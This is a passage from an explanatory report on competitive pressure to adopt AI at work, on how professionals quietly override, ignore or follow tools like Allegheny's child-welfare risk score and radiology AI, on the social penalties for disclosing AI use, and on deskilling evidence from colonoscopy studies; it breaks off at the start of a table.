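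Now suppose that AI saves so much time that they get 3.5 each when they both use it. Each still does better by using AI whatever the other does, so they behave as before. But they end up with more than the 3 they would get without AI, so they are no longer in a trap. They may still believe that AI makes their work worse but think the extra free time makes up for it.

Watching what people do can't distinguish these two cases, but asking what they would pay for a change can:

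| | Trap (2 each when both use AI) | No trap (3.5 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna stops alone | Falls from 2 to 1, so she wants at least 1 in compensation | Falls from 3.5 to 1, so she wants at least 2.5 |
| Both stop | Rises from 2 to 3, so she would pay up to 1 | Falls from 3.5 to 3, so she wants at least 0.5 |

Anna wants compensation for stopping alone in both cases. Only in the trap would she pay for everyone to stop.

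Two people who compete for years might escape the trap by agreeing not to use AI, with each threatening to use it permanently if the other breaks the agreement. Breaking the agreement gives a payoff of 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, while keeping it gives 3 every year. If both care only about their total payoffs, keeping the agreement is worthwhile when there is at least a 50% chance each year that they will still be competing the next. But Anna has to be able to tell whether Ben is secretly using AI, which is hard with one rival and practically impossible with thousands of strangers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a theoretical paper on such games, treats obstacles to enforcing an agreement as a condition separate from the payoffs. It also notes that people in this situation may not realise they would all gain from cooperating.

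*Cognitive Debt* (2026) models an arms race among many people, in which anyone who uses less AI risks a penalty for falling short of a benchmark. The report writer whose manager made ten reports a week the norm faced this kind of penalty. The model also includes a loss that Anna and Ben might overlook. Everyone benefits from living among people who can check AI's output, and each person who stops practising makes that ability a little scarcer. Models like these show that a trap is possible, but measurements are needed to find out whether one exists.

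### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, made such measurements for social media. In the summer of 2023 they asked American college students what it would take for them to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. The main samples contained 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student considered three situations:

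1. Only she deactivates her account.
2. The researchers have also offered to pay all the other participating students at her university to deactivate theirs.
3. All participating students deactivate their accounts together, including her. Here she could ask for money or offer to pay.

The first question involved real money. A computer drew an offer, and if a student selected for the study had been willing to accept less, she received the amount offered for deactivating. Asking for more than she wanted could not raise the offer and might lose her the deal, so she had good reason to answer honestly.

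| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only I stop | want $55 | want $47 |
| The others have been asked to stop too | want $39 | want $37 |
| We all stop together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

By this measure, 60% of active TikTok users and 46% of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked them why they still used the platform, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

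The researchers' framework connects these amounts:

value of keeping one's account = value of the platform's existence − well-being of someone left out.

The average TikTok user is $24 worse off when everyone has TikTok than if nobody had it, but would be $79 worse off as the only one without it. Having TikTok is therefore worth $55 to a user when everyone else has it. That figure reflects how unpleasant it is to be left out, but an economist who looked only at it would conclude that TikTok benefits its users.

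People who had stayed off TikTok apparently wanted it gone even more than its users did. The average amount people would pay to have it switched off rose from $24 to $43 when non-users were included, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026). If AI at work is similar, professionals who refuse to use it may be losing the most from its spread, and a survey of users would miss them.

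The researchers repeated the experiment with map and navigation apps. Students still wanted compensation for losing the apps, even if everyone else lost them too, so the method doesn't classify every popular product as a trap.

The estimates for social media may exaggerate the trap, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 39% of those who refused. But students put the chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would happen at only about 45%. Those who thought it more likely placed a higher value on the deactivation, so scepticism probably lowered the estimates.

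### Parents who buy AI and want it banned

Nobody seems to have used this method to study AI at work. The closest study, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), asked parents of teenagers in the United States, Britain and Canada how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. As in the TikTok study, some parents' answers had real consequences.

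Each parent gave four prices, for cases where 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average price was about $11, or more than 60%, higher in the 80% case than in the 20% case. In follow-up experiments, parents who learned that more teenagers used AI did not rate it significantly higher or become less likely to want it banned. This suggests that the price did not rise simply because parents took other families' use as a sign that AI is good.

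The researchers also told some parents about an experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions later scored nearly 20% lower on a test without it. These parents' beliefs about AI became much more negative, but they were willing to pay about as much as before. However, 57% of them said they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this, since bad news about AI makes a ban more attractive without making it any easier for one family to abstain.

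Still, the question about a ban was hypothetical, and parents did not have to pay for one. Asking for all four prices side by side may also have encouraged them to vary their answers. Above all, parents aren't professionals. A teenager's exam results matter largely in comparison with other teenagers', whereas a programmer who works faster also produces more software. AI at work therefore leaves more room for everyone to gain, as in the game where both players get 3.5.

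Opinion polls don't settle this either. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a YouGov poll in which 42% of British adults would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, but the sample was the general public, including people who never use it. Platformer describes a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers by Section, an AI consulting firm, in which 40% would be fine "never using AI again". That 40% may include people who would happily stop even if their colleagues carried on, and competition isn't what keeps those people using AI. A better survey would ask professionals who use AI how they would feel about stopping alone and about everyone in their field stopping.

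### Researchers, journalists and artists

Software engineering researchers compete for funding and for space in a few leading journals and conferences. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* surveyed 457 of them between June and September 2025. Among those who used generative AI for research, 55% felt pressure to use and learn about it, and 58% felt pressure to link their research to it or to work with AI researchers. One complained that a project proposal "MUST mention something about GenAI; otherwise, you're irrelevant".

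The second kind of pressure affects what people study. A researcher may choose an AI topic to win a grant and still write every word of the paper herself. The first kind is more relevant here, but the survey doesn't show how many of the 55% think AI makes their own work worse. Early-career researchers were more likely to use AI for research (86%) than senior ones (66%). They have more to lose by falling behind, which could explain the gap, but they may also find new tools easier to learn.

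Journalists in Bangladesh seem to feel competitive pressure to use AI, even with hardly any pressure from employers. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence Adoption Among Bangladeshi Journalists*, Murtuza and Oliullah (2025) interviewed 23 journalists recruited through personal contacts. Only one worked for an organisation that required staff to use AI. Most had learned about the tools from friends and colleagues, and believed that nearly all journalists in the country used them. One senior reporter said they had to keep pace or fall behind, "because we need it to survive".

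Almost all of the journalists worried about inaccurate or misleading output, and one felt that "the brain is becoming lazy". But they also described benefits unrelated to competition, such as finishing a 25-minute task in five minutes or translating between English and Bangla. A senior television reporter thought that AI could improve the quality of journalism if people used it properly. These journalists might well keep using AI for many tasks even if all their competitors stopped.

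People can feel intense competition from AI without using it. In a survey of visual artists by Jiang and colleagues, 80% believed they competed with generative AI and 54% said it had reduced their income, yet 85% never used it in their work. Artists often encountered it anyway. Some clients sent AI-generated images for them to build on, and a third of respondents said people now expected work sooner. Encouragement to use AI came mostly from employers in more formal workplaces, while many freelancers' clients discouraged it. One illustrator said art directors would blacklist anyone they caught using it.

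Critics of AI are probably over-represented in the survey, but the artists' answers reveal a weakness in the game of Anna and Ben. In the game, clients have to hire one of the two, whereas a client with an image generator can do without either. Even if all artists abstained, they would still lose some commissions to AI, so Anna and Ben may each get less than the 3 shown in the table for abstaining together.

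Professionals can also settle for lower quality because of the tool itself. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI gave professional illustrators quick early progress but made further effort much less rewarding. Many accepted a worse final image to save time, a choice that can make sense even for someone with no competitors.

### Translators and the falling price of a word

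Translators were correcting machine drafts long before ChatGPT. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites a 2014 industry report in which about 39% of respondents used machine translation. A separate series, the European Language Industry Survey, found machine translation in more than 30% of translation businesses in 2023, 40% in 2024 and over 50% in 2025. ATC (2026), the association of British translation companies, reports that language companies now "almost universally" use AI, though to very different extents.

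Agencies pay less for post-editing than for translation from scratch. Boing Boing's *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (2026) says post-editing pays 50% to 70% of what human translation used to pay. It also gives typical rates of $0.05 to $0.15 a word for post-editing and $0.15 to $0.30 for human work. Those rates work out to a third as much at the low end and half as much at the high end, which doesn't match the first estimate, so these figures are only a rough guide.

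Whether post-editing (correcting machine translations) leaves translators worse off depends on how much faster it makes them. In a hypothetical example, a translator produces 2,000 words a day unaided and 3,000 by post-editing. At first both kinds of work pay $0.20 a word, so the translator earns $400 a day unaided and $600 by post-editing. Once most translators post-edit, competition pushes the rate down to $0.12, and clients won't pay more for unaided work. The translator then earns $360 a day by post-editing, which is less than the original $400, but would earn only $240 unaided.

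| | Most others translate unaided ($0.20) | Most others post-edit ($0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| She translates unaided | $400 a day | $240 a day |
| She post-edits | $600 a day | $360 a day |

These amounts follow the same order as the 3, 1, 4 and 2 in the first table. She earns more by post-editing whatever the others do, but once everyone post-edits, she earns $40 a day less than when nobody did. If post-editing doubled her speed to 4,000 words, she would earn $480 a day at the lower rate, and the financial trap would disappear. A translator on 70% of the old rate has to work about 1.4 times as fast to earn the same, and one on 50% has to work twice as fast, and both need enough work to fill the day. If she takes pride in her translations and thinks post-editing spoils them, matching her old income won't fully make up for that.

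Translators who believe that post-editing changes their work are right. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared post-edited and unaided translations in three collections of news and subtitles, covering five language combinations. The post-edited texts had a less varied vocabulary, with a ratio of different words to total words about 1% to 5% lower. They also contained a smaller share of nouns, verbs and other words that carry most of the meaning. In two of the three collections, their sentence lengths were closer to those of the original. The likely reason is that machines tend to produce the most common translations, and an editor who has already read the draft restores only part of the variety.

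The differences are small, and the comparison has flaws. Some of the unaided translators may not have been professionals, and in one collection they worked from a different language than the machine. The machine drafts also came from systems built before 2019, so current AI might produce more varied ones. Less variety is a loss in a novel, but an instruction manual should use the same word for the same part every time. Earlier studies that Toral reviews found that post-edited translations had about as few mistakes as unaided ones, or fewer.

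Readers seem to care less than professionals do. Toral describes a 2009 study in which French-speaking Canadians compared translations of short government texts, taking into account how long each took and what it cost. The unaided translation was preferred by 71% of participants, but by only 56% once language professionals, who made up half the group, were excluded. This implies that about 86% of the professionals preferred it. Among English speakers in the same study, 8% preferred the unaided translation and 87% chose one of the post-edited versions.

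A translator can be right that her unaided work is better and still lose the job, because few clients want to pay for the difference. This may be good for clients. Someone who needs to understand a notice about rubbish collection benefits from a cheap translation today, even if the prose is a little flat. But the same competition could harm readers of a medical leaflet, who can't recognise a mistake and so can't choose the more careful translator.

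Low rates for post-editing also don't prove that translators would be better off if they all refused it. Agencies could sell unedited machine translation instead, and some clients would accept it. Rates would also have fallen if machine drafts had improved and needed less work. To show that competition traps translators, we would need to know what they would earn if neither they nor their clients used machine translation, and whether they would prefer that.

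### Is abstaining as costly as people fear?

Most of the evidence for competitive pressure is about what people expect to happen to them. In the KPMG and Melbourne survey, half of employees felt they would be left behind without AI, but this doesn't show that people who avoid AI lose pay or promotions.

Whether Anna and Ben are trapped depends on the size of the real penalty for abstaining alone. Suppose that in the first game a lone abstainer actually gets 2.5 instead of 1. If Ben uses AI, Anna now does better by abstaining (2.5) than by using it too (2). But if both wrongly believe that abstaining alone would leave them with 1, they will both keep using AI and getting 2. Unlike in a real trap, learning the truth would help them, because either could then do better by abstaining alone.

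Using AI can also hurt workers' prospects if other people know about it. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. Whether they won a contract extension depended partly on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on AI, workers followed its recommendations less and performed worse. In this case, competing for more work led people to use too little AI.

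They had some reason to worry about their image. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), 491 participants could spend their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had completed a task with or without AI. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied on AI entirely. In an Atlassian experiment, 961 American office workers judged identical work from a colleague who either did or did not disclose using AI. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-profile project when the colleague disclosed using it.

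These penalties apply only to AI use that others can see. A professional who uses AI secretly can work faster without the stigma, so disapproval may push people to hide their AI use more than to give it up. The tasks were also artificial or hypothetical, and in a real office, a manager who disapproves of AI may still promote the person who finishes first.

Many people with access to AI don't use it. Fortune (2026) reports that 46% of these workers in the United States prefer to keep working as they do now. About four in ten cited ethical opposition, and similar shares cited privacy concerns or didn't believe AI could help with their work. Roughly a quarter had tried it at work and found it unhelpful. Not using AI may be hurting some of them without their realising it, but competition evidently hasn't forced everyone to use it.

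A few professionals have made not using AI a selling point. One illustrator in the survey by Jiang and colleagues has built a clientele partly by not using generative AI. Another artist said that the spread of AI images had "just brought me more customers". Many conventions ban AI art from the areas where artists sell their work, so artists don't have to compete with it there.

If one client in ten will pay extra for human work, this approach can support roughly one artist in ten, and the premium will shrink if many more try it. Clients also need to know which artists are telling the truth about not using AI. Some artists who never use it have been accused of doing so, and one now records the process of making most pieces as proof. A translator or consultant would find it harder to prove, since a recording of someone typing doesn't show where the sentences came from.

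## What do professionals do when they disagree with the tool, and do managers find out?

Employers and competitors can push a professional into using AI, but they have less control over what she does when she thinks its answer is wrong. She may overrule it, work around it or go along with it. Most of these responses look the same in an organisation's records, so managers often don't find out that their staff disagree with a tool. Surveys tend to miss these responses too. The best evidence comes from researchers who sat beside professionals at work and asked about each decision as it was made.

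### A risk score at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a hotline for reporting suspected mistreatment of children. A call screener takes the report, looks up the family's records and recommends whether the county should investigate, and then a supervisor decides. Since 2016, both have also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses hundreds of items from public records to estimate the risk that the child will later enter foster care. Scores run from 1 (low risk) to 20 (high).

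Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The staff compared the model's score with what they had learned from the phone call. In one case, they thought the score was high mainly because the model had counted the child's father, whom they knew to be in jail and out of contact, so they overrode it. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and the staff chose to investigate.

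These seem like good reasons to depart from a score. Kawakami and colleagues also cite an earlier statistical analysis of the same hotline by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that staff could reliably detect and override wrong scores.

The staff were sometimes wrong about the tool. The county told them little about how it worked, because the tool's designers feared that people who knew would manipulate what they entered. Screeners made a game of guessing scores and learned from the results. Many came to believe that including more people in a report raised its score. More parents or alleged perpetrators did raise it, but more children lowered it. A screener who discounted a high score because the family had six children would have been discounting a score that the number of children had already lowered.

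Some disagreements arose because staff mostly wanted to know whether a child was in danger now, whereas the model estimated what might happen over the next two years. A teenager who skips school may be safe this week and still have a high score because of the family's history, so the supervisor's judgment and the model's score could both be right.

### Following the score to stay out of trouble

At the time of the study, the county expected an investigation whenever the score was 18 or higher. A supervisor who wanted to close such a report had to override the tool and explain why in writing. An analytics team discussed how often supervisors overrode the tool at monthly meetings. Several people sensed that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken limit on overrides.

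Some therefore agreed with the score against their own judgement. One explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". They may also have wanted to avoid the written explanation, which staff found tedious.

Following the score is also the safer choice for a supervisor who worries about blame. If she closes a report with a score of 19 and the child is later hurt, the file will contain her signed decision to disregard a warning. If she orders an investigation that finds nothing, the burden falls on the family and the caseworker, and hardly anyone will blame her. One supervisor said caseworkers had complained about being sent to investigate such cases, and that the decision was hard to explain because caseworkers couldn't see the score.

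The override form was partly meant to let staff report mistakes in the tool. Many thought filling it in was a waste of time, because they got no reply or got one that defended the score. "We are told why we're wrong," one said. The county did add broad types of allegation to the model in 2018 at the staff's request. But the staff believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before, and they discussed its behaviour with one another less.

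Thirteen people at one agency are too few to show how often professionals follow a score they disagree with. But in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department describes the tool's decisions as defaults and says supervisors still regularly override them. The county also has a default in the other direction. The software preselects no investigation if the score is 12 or lower and all the children are at least seven. Following that default against one's own judgement could be worse than making a needless visit, because it could leave a child in danger.

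### What an override rate can hide

The number of overrides is a misleading measure of whether staff trust a tool if they think the number should stay low. Suppose 100 reports reach the threshold in a month and supervisors want to close 30 of them. They believe more than 15 overrides would attract attention, so they close 15 and send the other 15 for investigation against their own judgement.

| | Tool as it is now | Tool after it gets worse |
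|---|---|---|
| Reports supervisors would like to close | 30 | 40 |
| Reports they close | 15 | 15 |
| Investigations they think are needless | 15 | 25 |
| Agreement that managers see | 85% | 85% |
| Real agreement | 70% | 60% |

Managers overestimate agreement in both columns. They also can't see that the tool has got worse, because the number of overrides stays at 15. Staff only have to believe there is a limit on overrides for this to happen, even if nobody lies and managers never set one.

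### Three radiology departments

Professionals can also look at a tool's answer, as required, and then ignore it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. They spent ten months there from January 2019, observing for more than 500 hours and recording over 1,000 cases.

Radiologists in three departments that used AI tools formed their own opinion before opening the tool's result, which usually differed from theirs and came without an explanation.

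| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Detailed CT scans of the chest | Eight mammogram images | One X-ray of the hand |
| Workload | Heavy, but with time for careful deliberation | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses |
| Usual response to a different result | Investigated it, and regularly changed their opinion | Looked briefly and dismissed it | Looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed their opinion |

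The lung radiologists checked each spot the tool had marked by zooming in, changing the contrast, scrolling through the surrounding tissue and comparing older scans. One was puzzled by three marks on areas he had not flagged himself. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the tool was down one afternoon, a colleague put off finishing a case, hoping it would come back.

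The tool made many more marks than breast radiologists considered useful. One said that it "isn't helping anybody" and only added a step. Their workload also made it hard to find time to investigate disagreements. At three minutes each, 100 patients a day take five hours. If 80 of the tool's results differ from the radiologist's opinion and each takes one more minute to investigate, she needs another 80 minutes a day.

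Time pressure doesn't fully explain the difference, because the lung radiologists were busy too. They made time because they believed the tool sometimes found things they had missed. They also had more to look at, since a second inspection of a CT scan can reveal something new. The bone-age radiologists could only go back to the same X-ray and textbook. Their tool gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months, but they were used to working in whole years and couldn't tell where the extra precision came from.

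Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell which department made better decisions because they lacked data on patients' long-term outcomes. The breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss most of the tool's marks. In one case, though, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague who studied the new images judged it benign. Giving more weight to the absence of a mark might have spared the patient a second visit. Almog cites research suggesting that professionals in hiring, radiology and pretrial courts follow AI recommendations too little.

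All three departments appeared to be using their tools, since the radiologists routinely opened the results. A manager who counted clicks would have found little difference between the department that relied on its tool and the two that mostly ignored theirs. The tools dated from 2019, and a current one might be more accurate or give better explanations, but counting clicks would be no better at showing whether radiologists relied on it.

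### Recruiters who feel in control

A professional can disagree with a tool only if she notices what it has done. The Allegheny score and the marks on a scan are hard to miss, but a summary can change a decision without anyone realising there was something to question.

For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025. Most felt they alone controlled their hiring decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" But they also described using generative AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise what candidates had said. One recruiter passed AI summaries of interviews on to the hiring manager, who chooses the candidate. Full transcripts were available, but the recruiter said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to read them.

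Another recruiter used an AI agent to screen applicants. It approved about 15% of them, and she said she could "almost blindly" move these on to an interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent only did what she told it.

In an invented example, a candidate spends ten minutes of an interview explaining how she rescued a failing project. The AI tool summarizes this as "managed a project that finished late", and the hiring manager turns her down. He made the decision himself and could have ignored the summary, but he had no reason to because he didn't know what it had left out. The recruiter heard the full answer and might have objected, but only if she had compared the summary with her memory of the interview.

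Most of these recruiters trusted the AI or thought its part in the decision was too small to matter, so they weren't using it against their own judgement. Some had little choice about using it. One said her company's goals for the next year included using AI to be more productive in every department. The researchers looked for people who used generative AI in hiring, so the study leaves out recruiters who had rejected it. They also didn't compare the summaries with the interviews, so they can't show how often a summary misled anyone.

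### Five ways to respond to a tool

The field studies, together with the evidence on usage targets, suggest five common responses:

| Response | Example | What a manager can see |
|---|---|---|
| Open override | Allegheny staff overrode a high score because the father it counted was in jail | Disagreement and the reason for it |
| Quiet correction | An Allegheny worker held back when recording types of allegation that might raise the score unfairly | Agreement with a lower score |
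| Ignoring the tool | Breast radiologists opened the AI's marks and dismissed them | Use of the tool |
| Following it for protection from blame | Allegheny supervisors ordered investigations that they thought were unnecessary | Agreement |
| Performative use | Staff at a medical-device company repeated old queries to reach a monthly target | Use of the tool |

Only an open override leaves a clear record of disagreement. In Allegheny, overriding openly also took the most effort and attracted the most attention, which gave staff a reason to respond in another way.

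Of the five responses, only following the tool to protect themselves clearly involves professionals using it against their own judgement. People who ignore the tool or use it just for show still do the work as they think best, which protects quality only if their judgement is good. A radiologist who ignores a correct warning, for example, can seriously harm a patient.

A screener who quietly softens what she enters to correct a score may reach the right decision about one family, but she hides the error from the people who could fix the model. If many screeners do this, the model will look better than it is. The county may also use the altered records to build the next version of the model.

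How much protection a professional gets from following a tool depends on who assigns the blame. One lung radiologist said that "you're still responsible", whatever the AI has found. In a 2026 AJMC interview, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist who studies AI in radiology, discussed research suggesting that jurors assign responsibility differently depending on whether a radiologist using AI reviews the images once or twice. A radiologist who knows of this research could choose a procedure for how it would look in court, even if she doubted that it helped the patient.

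Overrides aren't always sincere either. In Almog's experiment, remote workers sorted images, saw the AI's recommendation after giving a first answer, and could then change their answer to match it. They switched in 30.5% of cases when an evaluator would see only their accuracy, and in 26.2% when the evaluator would also see how often they had switched. Their accuracy was 79.1% in the first condition and 76.4% in the second. Workers whose switching was visible rejected more of the AI's advice, including good advice, without getting better at picking out its mistakes.

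In Allegheny, monitoring apparently made people agree with the tool more than they wanted to, and in Almog's experiment it made them agree less. This is probably because the two groups had different ideas of what the observer wanted. The Allegheny staff feared being accused of not using the tool, while Almog's workers feared that heavy use would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. A manager who looks only at the rate of agreement can't tell whether either fear is affecting it, or which one.

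### What people think of colleagues who use AI

The fear of looking bad has some basis. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to think less of their competence and motivation, and others did. In the researchers' earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), participants judged employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who got help from another source or no help. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

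Reif told PsyPost, in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, that she became interested in the topic after talking to employees who hesitated to use generative AI because they worried about how it would look to others. They had no complaint about the output. Unlike people who use AI against their own judgement, these employees avoid a tool they think would help.

Other experiments have found the same penalty:

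- **Engineers.** Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had reviewers assess identical code. Reviewers who believed that the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, who therefore have more reason to hide their use of AI.
- **Doctors.** In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 participants read made-up advertisements for family doctors. They thought that doctors who said they used AI were less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and they were less willing to book an appointment.
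- **People who disclose.** Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In each one, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI.

Participants in experiments like these often judge strangers from a short description. A manager who has worked with someone for years has much better evidence of her ability and might care less about how she produced a report. But Almog told the evaluators that all the workers had strong records, and made sure the workers knew this. The workers still relied on the AI less when the evaluator could see their use of it.

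The penalty is also hard to defend as a way of predicting good work. Almog later asked some of the workers to evaluate one another. Their pay depended on how accurate their eventual partner would be in another round of the same task, again with AI, so they had no financial reason to mark anyone down for using it. Yet they penalised a worker slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one extra answer wrong.

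*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* suggests that admitting to AI use lowers trust because people assume a human does the work, so using AI seems to break a norm. If so, this penalty may shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. Most of these experiments are from 2025 or earlier, and attitudes may already be different in offices where everyone uses AI.

### How both use and doubt disappear from view

An employee can be rewarded for using AI and penalized for admitting it, sometimes by the same person. Shopify's chief executive, for example, expects all staff to use AI and complains about the careless work some of them produce with it. An employee in this position does best if her usage statistics show that she uses AI but any work that might disappoint someone shows no sign of it.

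Selective disclosure can badly distort what a manager learns about AI. Suppose a team writes 20 reports, 12 of them with AI, and three of the AI reports and one of the others contain a serious flaw. To show that they are using AI, the writers disclose it only on six reports that turned out well. The manager would then see no serious flaws in the six disclosed reports and four in the other 14, even though the reports written with AI were flawed twice as often.

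| | Reports | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written with AI | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Written without AI | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Disclosed as AI work | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| All other reports | 14 | 4 | 29% |

AI doubled the rate of serious flaws, but the manager sees six flawless AI reports and 14 others with four flaws among them. Although every disclosure was true, he could reasonably conclude that the team should use AI more.

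Hidden use can make a tool look worse than it is, as well as better. Readers often recognise AI work because it is clumsy. If the manager spots AI in the three flawed reports and in none of the nine good ones, he will think that every report written with AI is flawed.

Doubts are hard to voice because they can reflect badly on the person who raises them. An employee who says the AI version of her report was worse has to admit that she used AI, and her manager may conclude that she used it badly. If she says she works better without it, she may seem to be resisting the company's plans. When staff in Allegheny reported problems with the score, some felt the administration was defending the tool and undermining their expertise, and several gave up sending feedback. Managers may then take the silence to mean that the problems have gone away.

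Staff may also tell managers that AI helps more than they believe it does. At the company whose annual goals included AI, a leader had assigned each person on the recruiter's team to look for ways to use it more. Someone with that assignment is unlikely to report that she found none. In interviews that protected their identity, the recruiters described only marginal gains in efficiency, although some of their employers were investing heavily in training. There is other evidence that people overstate AI's benefits, such as METR's check on the most extreme claims in its survey of technical workers, but it covers only what people told researchers. They could have honestly misjudged the benefits as easily as exaggerated them to please. None of these studies compared what the same people say to their manager and in private, which would be necessary to prove that staff exaggerate to their managers.

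People sometimes hide their use of AI from researchers as well. Almog cites Ling, Kale and Imas, who found that respondents under-reported their use even in a university survey, where little was at stake. Surveys about AI at work may therefore underestimate how many people use it, particularly where colleagues disapprove.

### Why leaders may see a better tool than their staff do

Leaders' own experience of AI may also differ from their employees'. Gallup found that in American organisations that make AI tools available, 67% of leaders use AI at least a few times a week, compared with 52% of managers and 46% of employees who don't manage anyone. Gallup points out that leaders spend more of their time on writing, planning, analysis and communication, which today's tools handle readily.

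A director who uses AI every morning to condense long documents and draft emails may be right that it works well for her. She may then expect it to help a nurse or a structural engineer as much, though their hardest tasks are very different from hers. She can also judge a summary in a minute, whereas the engineer may need an afternoon to find the mistake in a calculation. The director and the engineer can disagree about AI even if both describe their own experience accurately.

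The Gallup figures measure how often people use AI, and frequent users don't necessarily think more highly of it. In a survey of opinions in the game industry, executives were more positive about generative AI than respondents as a whole. That gap might exist because executives use it for different tasks, but they also stand to gain more from lower costs and are less likely to lose work to the tools.

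A manager who doubts the tool might still not hear that her employees doubt it too. She usually sees their work only after someone has corrected the AI's mistakes, and she can't tell from a good report whether the corrections took five minutes or five hours. If employees make the corrections in the evening without pay, she will see high usage, good quality and deadlines met, and will probably decide that the tool is a success.

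## Does this kind of use weaken a professional's judgement?

Employees can correct an AI tool's mistakes only while they still know how to do the work themselves. If regular use weakens that ability, the organisation loses one of its last checks on the tool. Distrusting the tool seems to protect this ability only when it changes how people work. A translator who dislikes machine drafts but corrects them all day gets no more practice at translating from scratch than a colleague who likes them.

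A professional's judgement can weaken through three separate losses, shown here for a radiologist:

| Loss | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The skill itself | She can no longer recognise a small tumour | Her results without AI stay poor even when she tries hard |
| The habit of exercising it | She could find the tumour but has stopped searching carefully | Her results recover once she gets used to working alone again |
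| The authority to act on it | She sees the tumour but dares not depart from the tool's reading | Her private opinion differs from the report she signs |

Most studies measure how well people work without the AI after they have been using it. A poor result could mean that they have lost the skill, or that they still have it but no longer apply it fully. The difference matters because the habit of applying a skill is presumably quicker to restore than the skill itself.

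### Colonoscopy without AI in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did about half their examinations without it.

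The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients on days without AI in the three months afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Robert Wachter, a physician who spoke to Scientific American, thinks the findings suggest that even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their work as they come to depend on AI.

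But the software was not the only change between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose by 74%. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the colon.

The results from the days with AI also raise doubts. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, although that difference could be due to chance. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so if the doctors had only got worse at working alone, their results with AI should have been better than before. Detection would be lower both with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors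 had become less attentive on all days.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop was small enough to be chance. The rate at the centre that started highest fell by 12 points, but unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average anyway, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed, and these are the adenomas that matter most for preventing cancer.

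### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away again

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

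| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
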